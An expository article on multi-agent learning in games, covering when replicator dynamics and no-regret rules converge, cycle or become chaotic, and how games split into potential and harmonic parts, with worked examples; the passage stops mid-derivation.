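# When multi-agent AI training settles into equilibrium and when it cycles forever

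## What does it mean for learning agents to settle, cycle or behave chaotically?

In multi-agent learning, several AI systems train while their choices affect one another's results. Examples include two programs that improve at Go by playing each other and rival pricing programs in one online market. Each system adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward, which changes the problem the others face. Their joint behaviour may settle, cycle, or change so irregularly that no one can forecast it for long.

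Whether learning agents settle, cycle or behave chaotically depends on the learning rule and on how their incentives interact. A 2010 theorem shows that every finite game can be split into a potential part, in which the players act as if they shared one objective, and a harmonic part, in which the incentives to move towards and away from each outcome cancel.

### Games and equilibria

In the technical sense, a game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff (a number) each receives for every combination of actions. In Matching Pennies, a standard small example, two players simultaneously choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

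| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If player 1 plays Heads with probability p and player 2 plays Heads with probability q, player 1's expected payoff per round is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is the negative of that.

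In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the loser in each cell would gain 2 by switching. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2, where both actions earn each player zero on average. As long as one player stays at 1/2, the other loses nothing by drifting away and has no immediate incentive to return.

### Why several learners are harder than one

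When one agent trains alone in a fixed environment, its objective function stays the same throughout training. Suppose player 2 always plays Heads with probability q = 0.7. Player 1's payoff then rises with p at the constant rate 4q − 2 = 0.8, so a sensible learner increases p to 1 and stops.

If player 2 also learns, q starts to fall once p passes 1/2, because Tails then gives player 2 a higher expected payoff. When q drops below 1/2, player 1's payoff slope reverses, so p starts to fall too. Each player keeps adjusting to raise its own payoff, but neither settles on a strategy.

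Guarantees that hold for a single learner can fail when several agents learn together. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run reward of each action, finds the best policy under modest conditions when it learns alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that several Q-learners with partly conflicting aims can cycle instead. The definition of success also changes, because a lone agent aims to maximize expected reward, while the relevant target for several agents may be a Nash equilibrium (Ding, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

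The problem arises in three common settings:

- Self-play trains an agent against itself or earlier versions of itself, a method that *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) credits with superhuman play in chess and Go.
- Population training sets each new strategy against a varied pool of existing ones, which can make the result more robust than self-play does, according to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024).
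- An agent market, in the sense of Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, is one where programs set prices, place bids or order stock with little or no human intervention, and where each program's decisions alter the others' profits.

A moving objective can also help. In experiments on the card game Big 2, an agent that trained against its own current policy did slightly better than one that trained against saved earlier versions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) attributes this to the current-policy opponent improving in step with the learner, while old versions kept repeating mistakes that the learner already knew how to exploit.

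### Two learning rules and how they connect

The replicator dynamics began as a model of natural selection and now serve as a basic model of learning in continuous time. For one player they read:

dx(a)/dt = x(a) · [v(a) − v̄]

Here x(a) is the probability of action a, v(a) is the payoff of action a against the other players' current strategies, and v̄ = Σ x(b)v(b) is the player's current average payoff, summed over all actions b. Because of the term in brackets, an action's probability rises when its payoff is above the average and falls when it is below. The factor x(a) scales the change, so the probability of a rare action grows slowly at first, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

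In Matching Pennies the rule reduces to two equations:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p)

If the path starts at p = 0.5, q = 0.7, then p initially rises at rate 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, while q is momentarily still. The path then reaches p = 0.7, q = 0.5, where q falls at rate 0.2. It continues through p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and p = 0.3, q = 0.5, and returns to its starting point.

The other rule comes from machine learning and is designed to keep regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Suppose player 1 plays Heads ten times while player 2 plays Heads three times and Tails seven. Player 1 has earned 3 − 7 = −4. Playing Tails every time would have earned +4, so the regret is 8, or 0.8 per round. A no-regret rule drives the average regret per round to zero or below, whatever the other players do.

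Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) is the most widely used family of such rules. At each moment the player adopts the mixed strategy x that maximises

Σ x(a)y(a) − h(x)

The score y(a) is the total payoff that action a would have earned so far against the others' actual play, so the first term favours actions with high scores. The second term, h, is a penalty that is larger for strategies that concentrate probability on a few actions, and it keeps some probability on the others. Without it, the player would always put all its probability on the action with the highest score.

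The best-known penalty is the entropic one, h(x) = Σ x(a) ln x(a). Maximising the expression above, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives

x(a) = exp(y(a)) / Σ exp(y(b))

This is the exponential weights rule. The player chooses Heads with probability 0.73 if Heads leads Tails by one point, and with probability 0.95 if it leads by three.

In continuous time, exponential weights and the replicator dynamics are the same rule, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, set out. Take logarithms of the formula for x(a):

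ln x(a) = y(a) − ln Σ exp(y(b))

We then differentiate both sides with respect to time. The left side becomes (dx(a)/dt)/x(a). On the right, the score y(a) grows at rate v(a), and the last term grows at rate Σ x(b)v(b), which is v̄. Multiplying by x(a) gives the replicator equation.

Computers train in steps. At each step, the stepwise version of exponential weights multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(ηv(a)), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The replicator dynamics describe the limit as η approaches zero, and larger values of η can change the long-run behaviour.

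### The kinds of long-run behaviour

Learning settles if player 2 in Matching Pennies has the same payoffs as player 1, so that both want to match. The second equation becomes dq/dt = q(1 − q)(4p − 2), and from any start with p and q both above 1/2, both probabilities rise towards 1. This is convergence to a point, and the point is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who changes strategy alone does worse.

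In the original game the trajectory is a closed orbit. A different starting point gives a larger or smaller loop, and no loop attracts or repels nearby trajectories. In bigger games a path may never close exactly. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) gives the example of two points moving around equal circles at speeds whose ratio is irrational. The pair never repeats a position, but it keeps coming back close to earlier ones. This is an example of Poincaré recurrence, in which almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

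Unlike a recurrent orbit, an attracting cycle draws in trajectories from many starting points, so they approach the same loop regardless of which of those points they started from. The classic case is Lloyd Shapley's variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. Fictitious play is a learning rule in which each player makes the best reply to the opponent's average past play. The game's only equilibrium has all three actions equally likely, but under the continuous version of fictitious play almost all trajectories approach a six-sided loop instead, as *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) recounts.

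Trajectories can also spiral outwards to the boundary, where some probabilities are zero or close to it. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows this for Matching Pennies under stepwise FTRL with a quadratic rather than entropic penalty. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η². At η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per step and doubles about every 18 steps. Once play reaches the boundary, it cycles endlessly through best responses. The continuous-time version of the same rule stays on its loop, so the outward drift comes entirely from the step size.

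Chaos means that small differences at the start grow exponentially. A common measure is the Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long two runs that start a tiny distance apart stay within twice that distance. Better measurement therefore helps little, since a tenfold gain in precision extends a forecast by only three or four Lyapunov times. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) use the weather to distinguish chaos from mere instability. The weather is unstable because it changes from day to day, and chaotic because a slight disturbance now can alter it greatly later. They proved that exponential weights, updated in discrete steps, is chaotic even in Matching Pennies when one tracks the players' accumulated scores.

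These behaviours can overlap. In Matching Pennies, the same stepwise rule produces play that drifts to the boundary and is also chaotic. Chaos can also coexist with recurrence. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* discusses zero-sum games in which chaotic trajectories keep returning near their starting points without lowering the players' average payoffs.

These behaviours are harder to tell apart in a finite run than to define. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) simulated a variant of exponential weights that gradually gives old payoffs less weight. They ran it on randomly generated games and found fixed points, cycles and chaos. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling to a fixed point.

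### The last iterate and the time average

The last iterate is the set of strategies in use now. The time average is the average of all the strategies used so far, and it can settle while the last iterate keeps moving. This happens in Matching Pennies, where the players' strategies loop around the equilibrium without reaching it. Dividing the first replicator equation by p(1 − p) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln(p/(1 − p)). Over one full loop p returns to its starting value, so the total change is zero. The average of 4q − 2 over the loop is therefore also zero, which makes the average of q exactly 1/2, its equilibrium value. The same argument applies to p.

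The difference matters to anyone who stops a training run and uses the agents' final strategies. Suppose the run stops when player 2 is playing Heads with probability 0.7. An opponent who always plays Heads then wins 0.4 per round on average, but would break even against player 2's average strategy over the whole run. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to politics, where two competing parties may look moderate on average while their positions swing between extremes.

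Players can have low regret and still cycle. According to *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024), a player's total regret under exponential weights in continuous time never exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of actions. In Matching Pennies that limit is about 0.69, however long the players keep cycling.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

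When every player follows a no-regret rule, the average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution z over combinations of actions such that no player would earn more by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to their part of z. In symbols, for every player i and every action k,

uᵢ(k, z₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(z)

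where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and z₋ᵢ is the distribution of the other players' actions. If z records how often each combination has come up so far, the left side minus the right side is player i's average regret for not having always played k. The guarantee therefore follows directly from the definition of no regret.

In two-player zero-sum games the guarantee is strong, because the players' individual action frequencies in such a distribution form a Nash equilibrium. In other games it can be very weak. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example in which the distribution puts all its probability on strictly dominated actions, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players choose.

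Their example starts from a game in which two players earn 1 each if they coordinate on A or on B, and nothing otherwise. Each action also has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻, that works the same way but earns its user 0.2 less. If both players choose A⁻ in half of the rounds and B⁻ in the other half, always together, each earns 0.8 per round. Always playing A would have matched the other player only half the time and earned 0.5 per round on average, so neither player has any regret. Yet each could have earned 0.2 more in every round by playing A instead of A⁻ and B instead of B⁻. Regret does not measure this loss because it compares actual play only with playing a single action throughout.

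Many standard no-regret rules do abandon strictly dominated actions, so the example shows a gap in the general guarantee more than a fault in every algorithm. The guarantee also does not ensure that average play converges. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in Shapley's game, for a broad class of no-regret rules, the players' average action frequencies end up either at the equilibrium or on the six-sided loop, where they never settle.

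## How is a game split into a potential part and a harmonic part?

Candogan, Menache and colleagues proved in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) that every finite game splits into a potential part, a harmonic part and a nonstrategic part. The nonstrategic part consists of payoffs that their recipients cannot affect. The construction uses only the amount each player would gain by changing their own action, and these gains also drive the replicator dynamics and FTRL.

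### From payoffs to a graph of gains

The first step turns the payoff table into a graph. Each pure action combination becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if they differ in exactly one player's action. The edge carries a label, which is the gain to the player whose action changes. If only player i's action differs between combinations s and t, the label from s to t is

X(s, t) = uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s)

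Following an edge in the opposite direction reverses the sign of its label. In Matching Pennies, the edge from Heads–Heads to Heads–Tails is labeled 2 because player 2's payoff rises from −1 to +1. A node is a pure Nash equilibrium if no edge leading away from it has a positive label.

### The nonstrategic part

The labels are differences, so they omit any payoff a player receives regardless of their own action. The Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, shows how much the labels can omit.

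| | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the other player's cooperation adds 2. Every edge therefore has the label 1 in the direction of defecting. The 2 from the other player's cooperation does not appear on the graph.

The nonstrategic part of each payoff is the average that the player would earn over all their own actions while the others' actions stay fixed. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 2 for cooperating or 3 for defecting, so the average is 2.5 and subtracting it leaves −0.5 and +0.5. If player 2 defects, the average is 0.5 and the remainders are the same. A game is normalised when all these averages are zero, and every graph of gains belongs to exactly one normalised game.

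Removing the nonstrategic part changes neither the equilibria nor the replicator dynamics. The replicator dynamics stay the same because a player cannot affect this part of their payoff, so it adds the same amount to the payoff of every action and to the player's average payoff.

The nonstrategic part does change how good an equilibrium is for the players. In the table, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and pays each player 1, although mutual cooperation would pay each 2. If each player instead got the extra 2 when the other defected, the graph would be the same, but mutual defection would pay each player 3, the most either could get. Candogan and colleagues proved more generally that in a game with at least one pure equilibrium, changing only the nonstrategic part can make the pure equilibria exactly the Pareto-optimal combinations, those from which no change helps one player without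 hurting another. We therefore can't tell how good the outcome will be for the players just from knowing that learning will settle.

### Potential games and harmonic games

In a potential game, one function φ accounts for the gains of all the players. On every edge,

uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = φ(t) − φ(s)

φ is like a height assigned to each node, and each label is the difference in height between two nodes, so the labels around any closed loop add up to zero. The highest node is a pure Nash equilibrium because no player can move upwards from it by changing only their own action. Every finite potential game therefore has at least one pure equilibrium. The potential doesn't necessarily measure anyone's welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, φ is the number of players who defect.

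In a harmonic game, the gains balance at each node. For every combination s,

Σᵢ Σₜ [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(t)] = 0

where the inner sum runs over the combinations t that player i can reach from s by changing only their own action. If the labels were flows of water along the edges, as much would enter each node as leave it.

This condition almost rules out pure equilibria. At a pure equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so none of the brackets is negative. They add up to zero, so each must be zero, and every player is indifferent between all their actions. Almost no harmonic game has a node like that. Every harmonic game does have a mixed equilibrium in which all players choose uniformly at random. In two-player harmonic games with equal numbers of actions, this is almost always the only equilibrium. If one player has two actions and the other three, there are infinitely many, because the player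 with three can mix them in many ways that leave the other player indifferent.

### Splitting a game that is neither

Most games satisfy neither condition. The split then looks for the function φ whose differences come closest to the labels, in the sense of minimising

Σ [X(s, t) − (φ(t) − φ(s))]²

over all edges. Setting the derivative with respect to each φ(s) to zero gives one linear equation per node:

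Σₜ [φ(s) − φ(t)] = Σᵢ Σₜ [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(t)]

The left side sums the differences in φ over all the neighbours of s, which gives their net inflow at s. The right side is the net inflow of the original labels at s. The solution is unique except for a constant added to φ everywhere, which cancels out of the differences.

These differences form the potential part. The remainder on each edge,

h(s, t) = X(s, t) − (φ(t) − φ(s))

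has no net inflow at any node, so it is the harmonic part. The general theorem for flows on graphs, known as the Helmholtz decomposition, also allows a third part that circulates around triangles. A game has none. A triangle in its graph can only be one player switching between three actions, and that player's gains around the triangle cancel, because the player ends on the payoff they started with.

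The two parts are orthogonal, which is the equivalent for flows of being at right angles. To check this, multiply them edge by edge and add up the products. Collecting the terms at each node gives

Σ (φ(t) − φ(s)) h(s, t) = Σ φ(s) × (net inflow of h at s) = 0

The squared sizes of the two parts (the sums of their squared labels) therefore add up to the squared size of the whole, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The same calculation proves that the split is unique. If a game had two different splits, the difference between their potential parts would be both potential and harmonic, so it would be orthogonal to itself and therefore zero. When the parts are translated back into payoffs, they are unique only if they are normalised. Otherwise, as Legacci and colleagues point out, they are unique up to strategic equivalence, so nonstrategic payoffs can move between them.

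Because the potential and harmonic parts are orthogonal, we can measure how harmonic a game is by dividing the squared size of its harmonic part by the squared size of both parts together. This ratio is the harmonic share. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same split to define a related measure, potentialness.

As the number of players grows, a larger share of the numbers needed to describe a game belongs to its harmonic part. A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, which can be described by four independent numbers for the nonstrategic part, three for the potential part and one for the harmonic part. With ten players and two actions each, the counts are 5,120, 1,023 and 4,097. If each payoff is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the harmonic share averages 25% in the two-player game and 80% in the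 ten-player game. Games that people design or encounter are not random draws, so their shares can be very different.

### The two-by-two case

When two players have two actions each, the whole calculation reduces to taking an average. The four combinations are the corners of a square and the four edges form a single loop. Walk around it in one direction and write down the labels g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄. The harmonic part must be the same number h on every edge, since whatever enters a corner has to leave it along the next edge. The potential part adds up to zero around the loop. The four labels therefore add up to 4h, which gives

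h = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

and the potential part on each edge is the label minus h.

In Matching Pennies, if both players start on Heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to Tails. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching to Tails, player 2 gains 2 by returning to Heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same. The average gain per switch is 2, and subtracting it from each gain leaves zero for the potential part.

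The smallest priority game contains both parts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, studied agents that compete to go first, such as vehicles at a junction without signals. Two agents, numbered 0 and 1, each announce a priority level, low or high. The agent with the higher level goes first, agent 0 goes first in a tie, and whoever waits loses 1. The loop runs as follows:

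1. Both levels are low, so agent 1 waits. Agent 1 raises its level and gains 1.
2. Agent 0 now waits. It raises its level and gains 1.
3. Both levels are high and agent 1 waits again. Lowering its level gains it 0, because it still waits.
4. Agent 0 then lowers its level too and gains 0, because it still goes first.

The table sets this game beside three others.

| Game | Gains around the loop | Harmonic part on each edge | Potential part |
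|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Matching Pennies if both want to match | −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | −2, 2, −2, 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Smallest priority game | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2 |

In the priority game, the potential part is the incentive both agents share to raise their own level, and the harmonic part is the contest over who goes first. Each part has a squared size of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the harmonic share is one half.

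Even so, the priority game has two pure equilibria. In both, agent 0 chooses the high level and goes first, and agent 1's choice makes no difference. A game with a large harmonic part can therefore have pure equilibria, although a purely harmonic game almost never does.

If the harmonic part is small, any equilibrium of the closest potential game (the original game without its harmonic part) is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Candogan and colleagues proved that no player in the original game can gain more than 2α/√m by leaving it, where α is the size of the harmonic part (the square root of its squared size) and m is the smallest number of actions any player has. In the priority game, α = 1 and m = 2, so the bound is about 1.41. No agent can gain more than 1 in that game, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The closest potential game has its equilibrium where both levels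 are high, which happens to be an exact equilibrium of the original game too.

### Games with more players

Candogan and colleagues illustrate the split with three drivers who each choose one of two roads. Driver A loses 2 for every other driver on the same road. When B and C share a road, B loses 1 and C gains 1. A's choice of road doesn't affect B or C.

The split divides A's one-sided dislike into two relations that each affect both players. In the potential part, A and B avoid each other, and each loses 1 if they meet. In the harmonic part, A still loses 1 by meeting B, but B gains 1, so B chases A. Adding the parts restores the original game, since A loses 2 in total and B's gain cancels its loss. The same split applies to A and C. The relation between B and C is a pure chase, so it belongs entirely to the harmonic part. The harmonic share of the whole game is 60%.

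This pattern holds whenever payoffs are sums of separate interactions between pairs of players. The component of each interaction that gives both players the same payoff goes into the potential part, and the component that gives them opposite payoffs goes into the harmonic part. Incentives that depend only on a player's own action always go into the potential part.

Adding players can also shrink the harmonic share. Lin and colleagues applied the split to eight vehicles at an intersection with 16 conflicts, or pairs of vehicles whose paths cross. If every wait carries the same penalty, the squared size of the harmonic part is proportional to the number of conflicts. The squared size of the potential part is proportional, with the same constant, to the number of conflicts plus the number of pairs of conflicts that share a vehicle. There are 48 such pairs, so the harmonic share is 16/(16 +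 16 + 48), or one fifth. A vehicle with four conflicts has four reinforcing reasons to raise its level, whereas each contest over who goes first involves only two vehicles.

In a network, the split can show where the conflict comes from. Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, describe eight players deciding whether to acquire a good. Seven want to do what most of their neighbours do. The eighth would rather borrow the good from a neighbour than pay for it. Without this player's different motive, the game would be a potential game, and the harmonic part links only players close to the borrower. However, if two players both influence a third, the split may link them in the potential and harmonic parts even if neither affects the other's payoff in the original game.

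The main obstacle for larger systems is the size of the graph. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations, and each combination needs its own equation. Exact calculation is therefore limited to small games and games with a convenient structure, such as the priority games.

### Why zero-sum is not the opposite of potential

The distinction between potential and harmonic games is not the same as the distinction between cooperation and conflict. Candogan and colleagues show this with a simple example, given here with the action names of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

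| | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Defecting still adds exactly 1 to a player's own payoff whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two games therefore have the same graph, and both are potential games. All the conflict in the zero-sum version is in the nonstrategic part, because the other player's defection hurts each player but gives them no reason to change their own action.

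Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, characterised the games that have the same graph as both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. With two players, these are the games in which each player's gains depend only on their own actions. In almost all of them, each player has a dominant action, which is best whatever the other player does.

With three or more players, such games can involve real interaction. Suppose firms 1 and 2 each lose an amount that depends on how much both produce. Paying firm 3 twice that amount makes the three payoffs sum to zero, while charging firm 3 what each of the others loses gives all three firms identical payoffs. Neither change alters the graph, because firm 3 cannot affect the amount. This is why a standard model of three or more firms choosing their output is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a game with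 identical payoffs.

Zero-sum games behave very differently when the best action depends on what the opponent does. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where Scissors wins 2 from Paper and the other wins stay at 1, both players in equilibrium choose Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. The formulas in Candogan and colleagues' paper split this game into ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with a stake of 4/3, which is harmonic, and a potential part that rewards Scissors by 1/3 and penalises Paper by 1/3. The potential part makes up one seventeenth of the total squared size. The game has a potential part because harmonic games, as defined so far, always have an equilibrium in which each player chooses every action with equal probability, and this game does not.

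### Weighted harmonic games

Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposition of games*, removed this restriction with two sets of positive weights. The weight μᵢ(tᵢ) belongs to player i's action tᵢ, and the factor γᵢ(s₋ᵢ) rescales player i's gains and may depend on what the others do. A game is harmonic for these weights if, at every combination s,

Σᵢ Σₜ μᵢ(tᵢ) γᵢ(s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(t)] = 0

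Setting all the weights to 1 gives the original condition. If the γ factors are constant, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which players choose each action in proportion to its μ weight.

Every two-player zero-sum game that has a fully mixed equilibrium, one in which both players use all their actions, is harmonic with the right weights. The condition holds when γ is 1 and each μ weight is the equilibrium probability of that action. Player 2 uses every action in equilibrium, so it must be indifferent between them. When player 1 plays its equilibrium strategy, its expected payoff is therefore its equilibrium payoff, v, whichever action player 2 takes. Player 1's terms in the condition then add up to u₁(s) − v. By the same reasoning, player 2's terms add up to u₂(s) + v. The total is zero because u₂(s) = −u₁(s). The uneven version of Rock-Paper-Scissors is therefore purely harmonic with weights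 of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Weights also correct two odd results of the original split. Doubling player 1's payoffs in Matching Pennies doesn't change how either player should play, but the gains around the loop become 2, 4, 2, 4. Their average is 3, which leaves a potential part of −1, 1, −1, 1 and a harmonic share of 90% instead of 100%. Halving player 1's γ factor makes the game purely harmonic again. Listing player 1's Tails twice, as two actions with identical payoffs, lowers the unweighted harmonic share to about 91%. Dividing the weight of Tails between the two copies restores the share to 100%.

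For any choice of weights, Abdou and colleagues obtain a unique split whose parts are orthogonal under a measure of size that uses those weights. The harmonic share therefore depends on the weights. Even the unweighted share depends on how an analyst lists the actions and on the units of each agent's reward. A modest potential part may result only from these choices, so comparing shares between games makes sense only when the games follow the same conventions.

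### The split into common interest and conflict

An older way to divide a game gives every player the average payoff of all the players as a common-interest part, and treats each player's difference from that average as a zero-sum part. With two players, player 1's payoff becomes

u₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2

This split is also unique and orthogonal, but it divides payoff levels instead of gains, and it can overstate the conflict in a game. In the smallest priority game, exactly one agent always waits, so the payoffs always sum to −1. The common-interest part is a constant −1/2 for each agent, so it has no effect on their incentives. The game is therefore all conflict by this measure, although half of its incentives, measured by squared size, are potential.

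The same error occurs when each of two players earns 1 for one action and −1 for the other, regardless of what the opponent does. This potential game has no strategic interaction, but it still has a zero-sum part because one player earns more than the other whenever their actions differ. Candogan and colleagues prefer their own split partly because adding nonstrategic payoffs does not change its potential and harmonic parts.

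Hwang and Rey-Bellet combined the two approaches by first setting aside the nonstrategic part and then dividing the rest into three parts. In one of their examples, two players have three actions each. The game is the sum of a coordination game in which each player gets 2 for matching and loses 1 for not matching, Rock-Paper-Scissors, a bonus of 1 for using the first action, and nonstrategic payoffs. The coordination game and the bonus together form the potential part, and Rock-Paper-Scissors is the harmonic part. Their method also covers continuous choices, such as how much a firm produces.

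The normalised zero-sum part always equals the unweighted harmonic part if all players have the same number of actions. To see why, apply the harmonic condition to a normalised game. Each player's payoffs average zero over their own actions, so the condition reduces to

Σᵢ nᵢuᵢ(s) = 0

where nᵢ is the number of actions player i has. With equal numbers, this makes the payoffs add up to zero. If player 1 has two actions and player 2 has three, a normalised harmonic game might instead pay them 3 and −2 in one cell and −3 and 2 in another. Giving each of player i's actions a weight of 1/nᵢ removes the discrepancy, and a normalised game is then harmonic exactly when it is zero-sum.

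## How do agents learn in a purely potential game and in a purely harmonic one?

In a potential game, agents that learn in small steps increase the potential until they reach an equilibrium. In a harmonic game, the replicator dynamics and FTRL keep circling in continuous time. Finite steps and random noise both tend to push play away from the mixed equilibrium.

### Improving moves in a potential game

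Suppose players change their actions one at a time, and only when the change raises their own payoff. In a potential game, every such move raises the potential φ by exactly as much as the mover gains. Play can't return to an earlier combination of actions, because φ would have to fall on the way back. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own action.

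The argument, which goes back to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's 1996 work on potential games, also limits how many improving moves the players can make. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions, so they can make at most 1,023 improving moves.

The argument fails when players move simultaneously. For example, in the version of Matching Pennies where both players want to match, suppose player 1 starts on Heads and player 2 on Tails. Either would gain 2 by switching alone, but if both switch at once they mismatch again, and they can repeat this forever. The potential measures the effect of one player's change while the others stay fixed, so the guarantee holds only if players move one at a time or make changes so small that they barely interfere with each other.

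### The potential under the replicator dynamics

The replicator dynamics meet the small-change condition because they run in continuous time. To see what happens to the potential, let φ(x) be its expected value when the players use the mixed strategies x, and let φ(a, x₋ᵢ) be its expected value when player i plays a for certain. Differences in player i's payoff equal differences in φ for every combination of actions, so they are also equal on average:

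vᵢ(a) − v̄ᵢ = φ(a, x₋ᵢ) − φ(x)

By the chain rule, φ changes at the rate

dφ/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ φ(a, x₋ᵢ) · dxᵢ(a)/dt

Each player's probabilities always add up to one, so their rates of change add up to zero. Subtracting φ(x) from every φ(a, x₋ᵢ) therefore leaves the sum unchanged. Inserting the replicator equation then gives

dφ/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ xᵢ(a) [vᵢ(a) − v̄ᵢ]²

The right side is the variance of payoffs across each player's actions, summed over the players. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the actions each player uses earn the same payoff. In the matching game with p = q = 0.7, for example, Heads earns 0.4 and Tails earns −0.4. The variance is 0.134 for each player, so φ rises at 0.27.

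*What preferences can* (2026) notes that the potential φ is a Lyapunov function for broad classes of learning dynamics, meaning that it rises along every trajectory until the system comes to rest. (Some fields use a function that falls instead.) Under FTRL, φ rises because each player's strategy shifts towards the actions whose scores are growing fastest, which are the ones that raise φ.

A resting point of the replicator dynamics need not be an equilibrium, because an action with zero probability stays at zero even if its payoff is above average. A trajectory that starts with every probability positive cannot converge to a non-equilibrium resting point, because near that point the probability of an action with an above-average payoff would grow exponentially and move play away.

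Legacci and colleagues describe the replicator dynamics in a potential game as steepest ascent on the potential, with distance measured by the Shahshahani metric. This metric defines the squared length of a small change z as Σ z(a)²/x(a) rather than Σ z(a)². Changing a probability by 0.01 adds 0.0002 to the squared length if the probability is 0.5, but 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The same change therefore counts as a longer step when the action is rare, which is why the dynamics slow down near the boundary and never reach it. In any game, each player under the replicator dynamics climbs their own payoff as steeply as possible in this sense, and in a potential game all the players climb the same function, the potential.

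Convergence also holds in the more realistic case of exponential weights in discrete time, even when each player observes only the payoff of the action it played. The steps must be small enough, because large ones can produce chaos even in a potential game.

### Which equilibrium learning reaches

A potential game can have several equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. In the matching game, they reach Heads–Heads if p + q starts above 1 and Tails–Tails if it starts below 1. If p + q is exactly 1, they approach the mixed equilibrium at p = q = 1/2, but the slightest disturbance sends them to Heads–Heads or Tails–Tails instead.

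The equilibrium that learning reaches need not be the best one. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Choosing A is better only if the other player chooses it with probability above 1/4. If both start by choosing A with probability 0.2, their common payoff rises throughout learning, but only to a local maximum where both choose B and earn 1 each instead of 3.

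In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning can continuously lower every player's payoff. If each player defects with probability p, the replicator equation is dp/dt = p(1 − p), because defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff. Starting from p = 0.01, both players reach 0.99 after about 9.2 units of time. The potential, which is the expected number of defectors, rises from 0.02 to 1.98, while each player's payoff falls from 1.99 to 1.01.

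### The balance point of a harmonic game

In harmonic games, by contrast, improvement paths never terminate, as Mertikopoulos (2024) points out in *Learning in Harmonic Games*. Apart from trivial cases, a harmonic game has no pure equilibrium, so some player can always gain by switching actions. Because there are finitely many combinations of actions, the players must eventually return to one they have already played.

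Mixed strategies need a different argument, which starts from the weighted harmonic condition. In *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, Legacci and colleagues set the γ factors to 1 and average the condition over the players' mixed strategies. Write mᵢ for the sum of player i's μ weights, and qᵢ for the mixed strategy that plays each action in proportion to its weight. The condition becomes

Σᵢ mᵢ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(qᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] = 0

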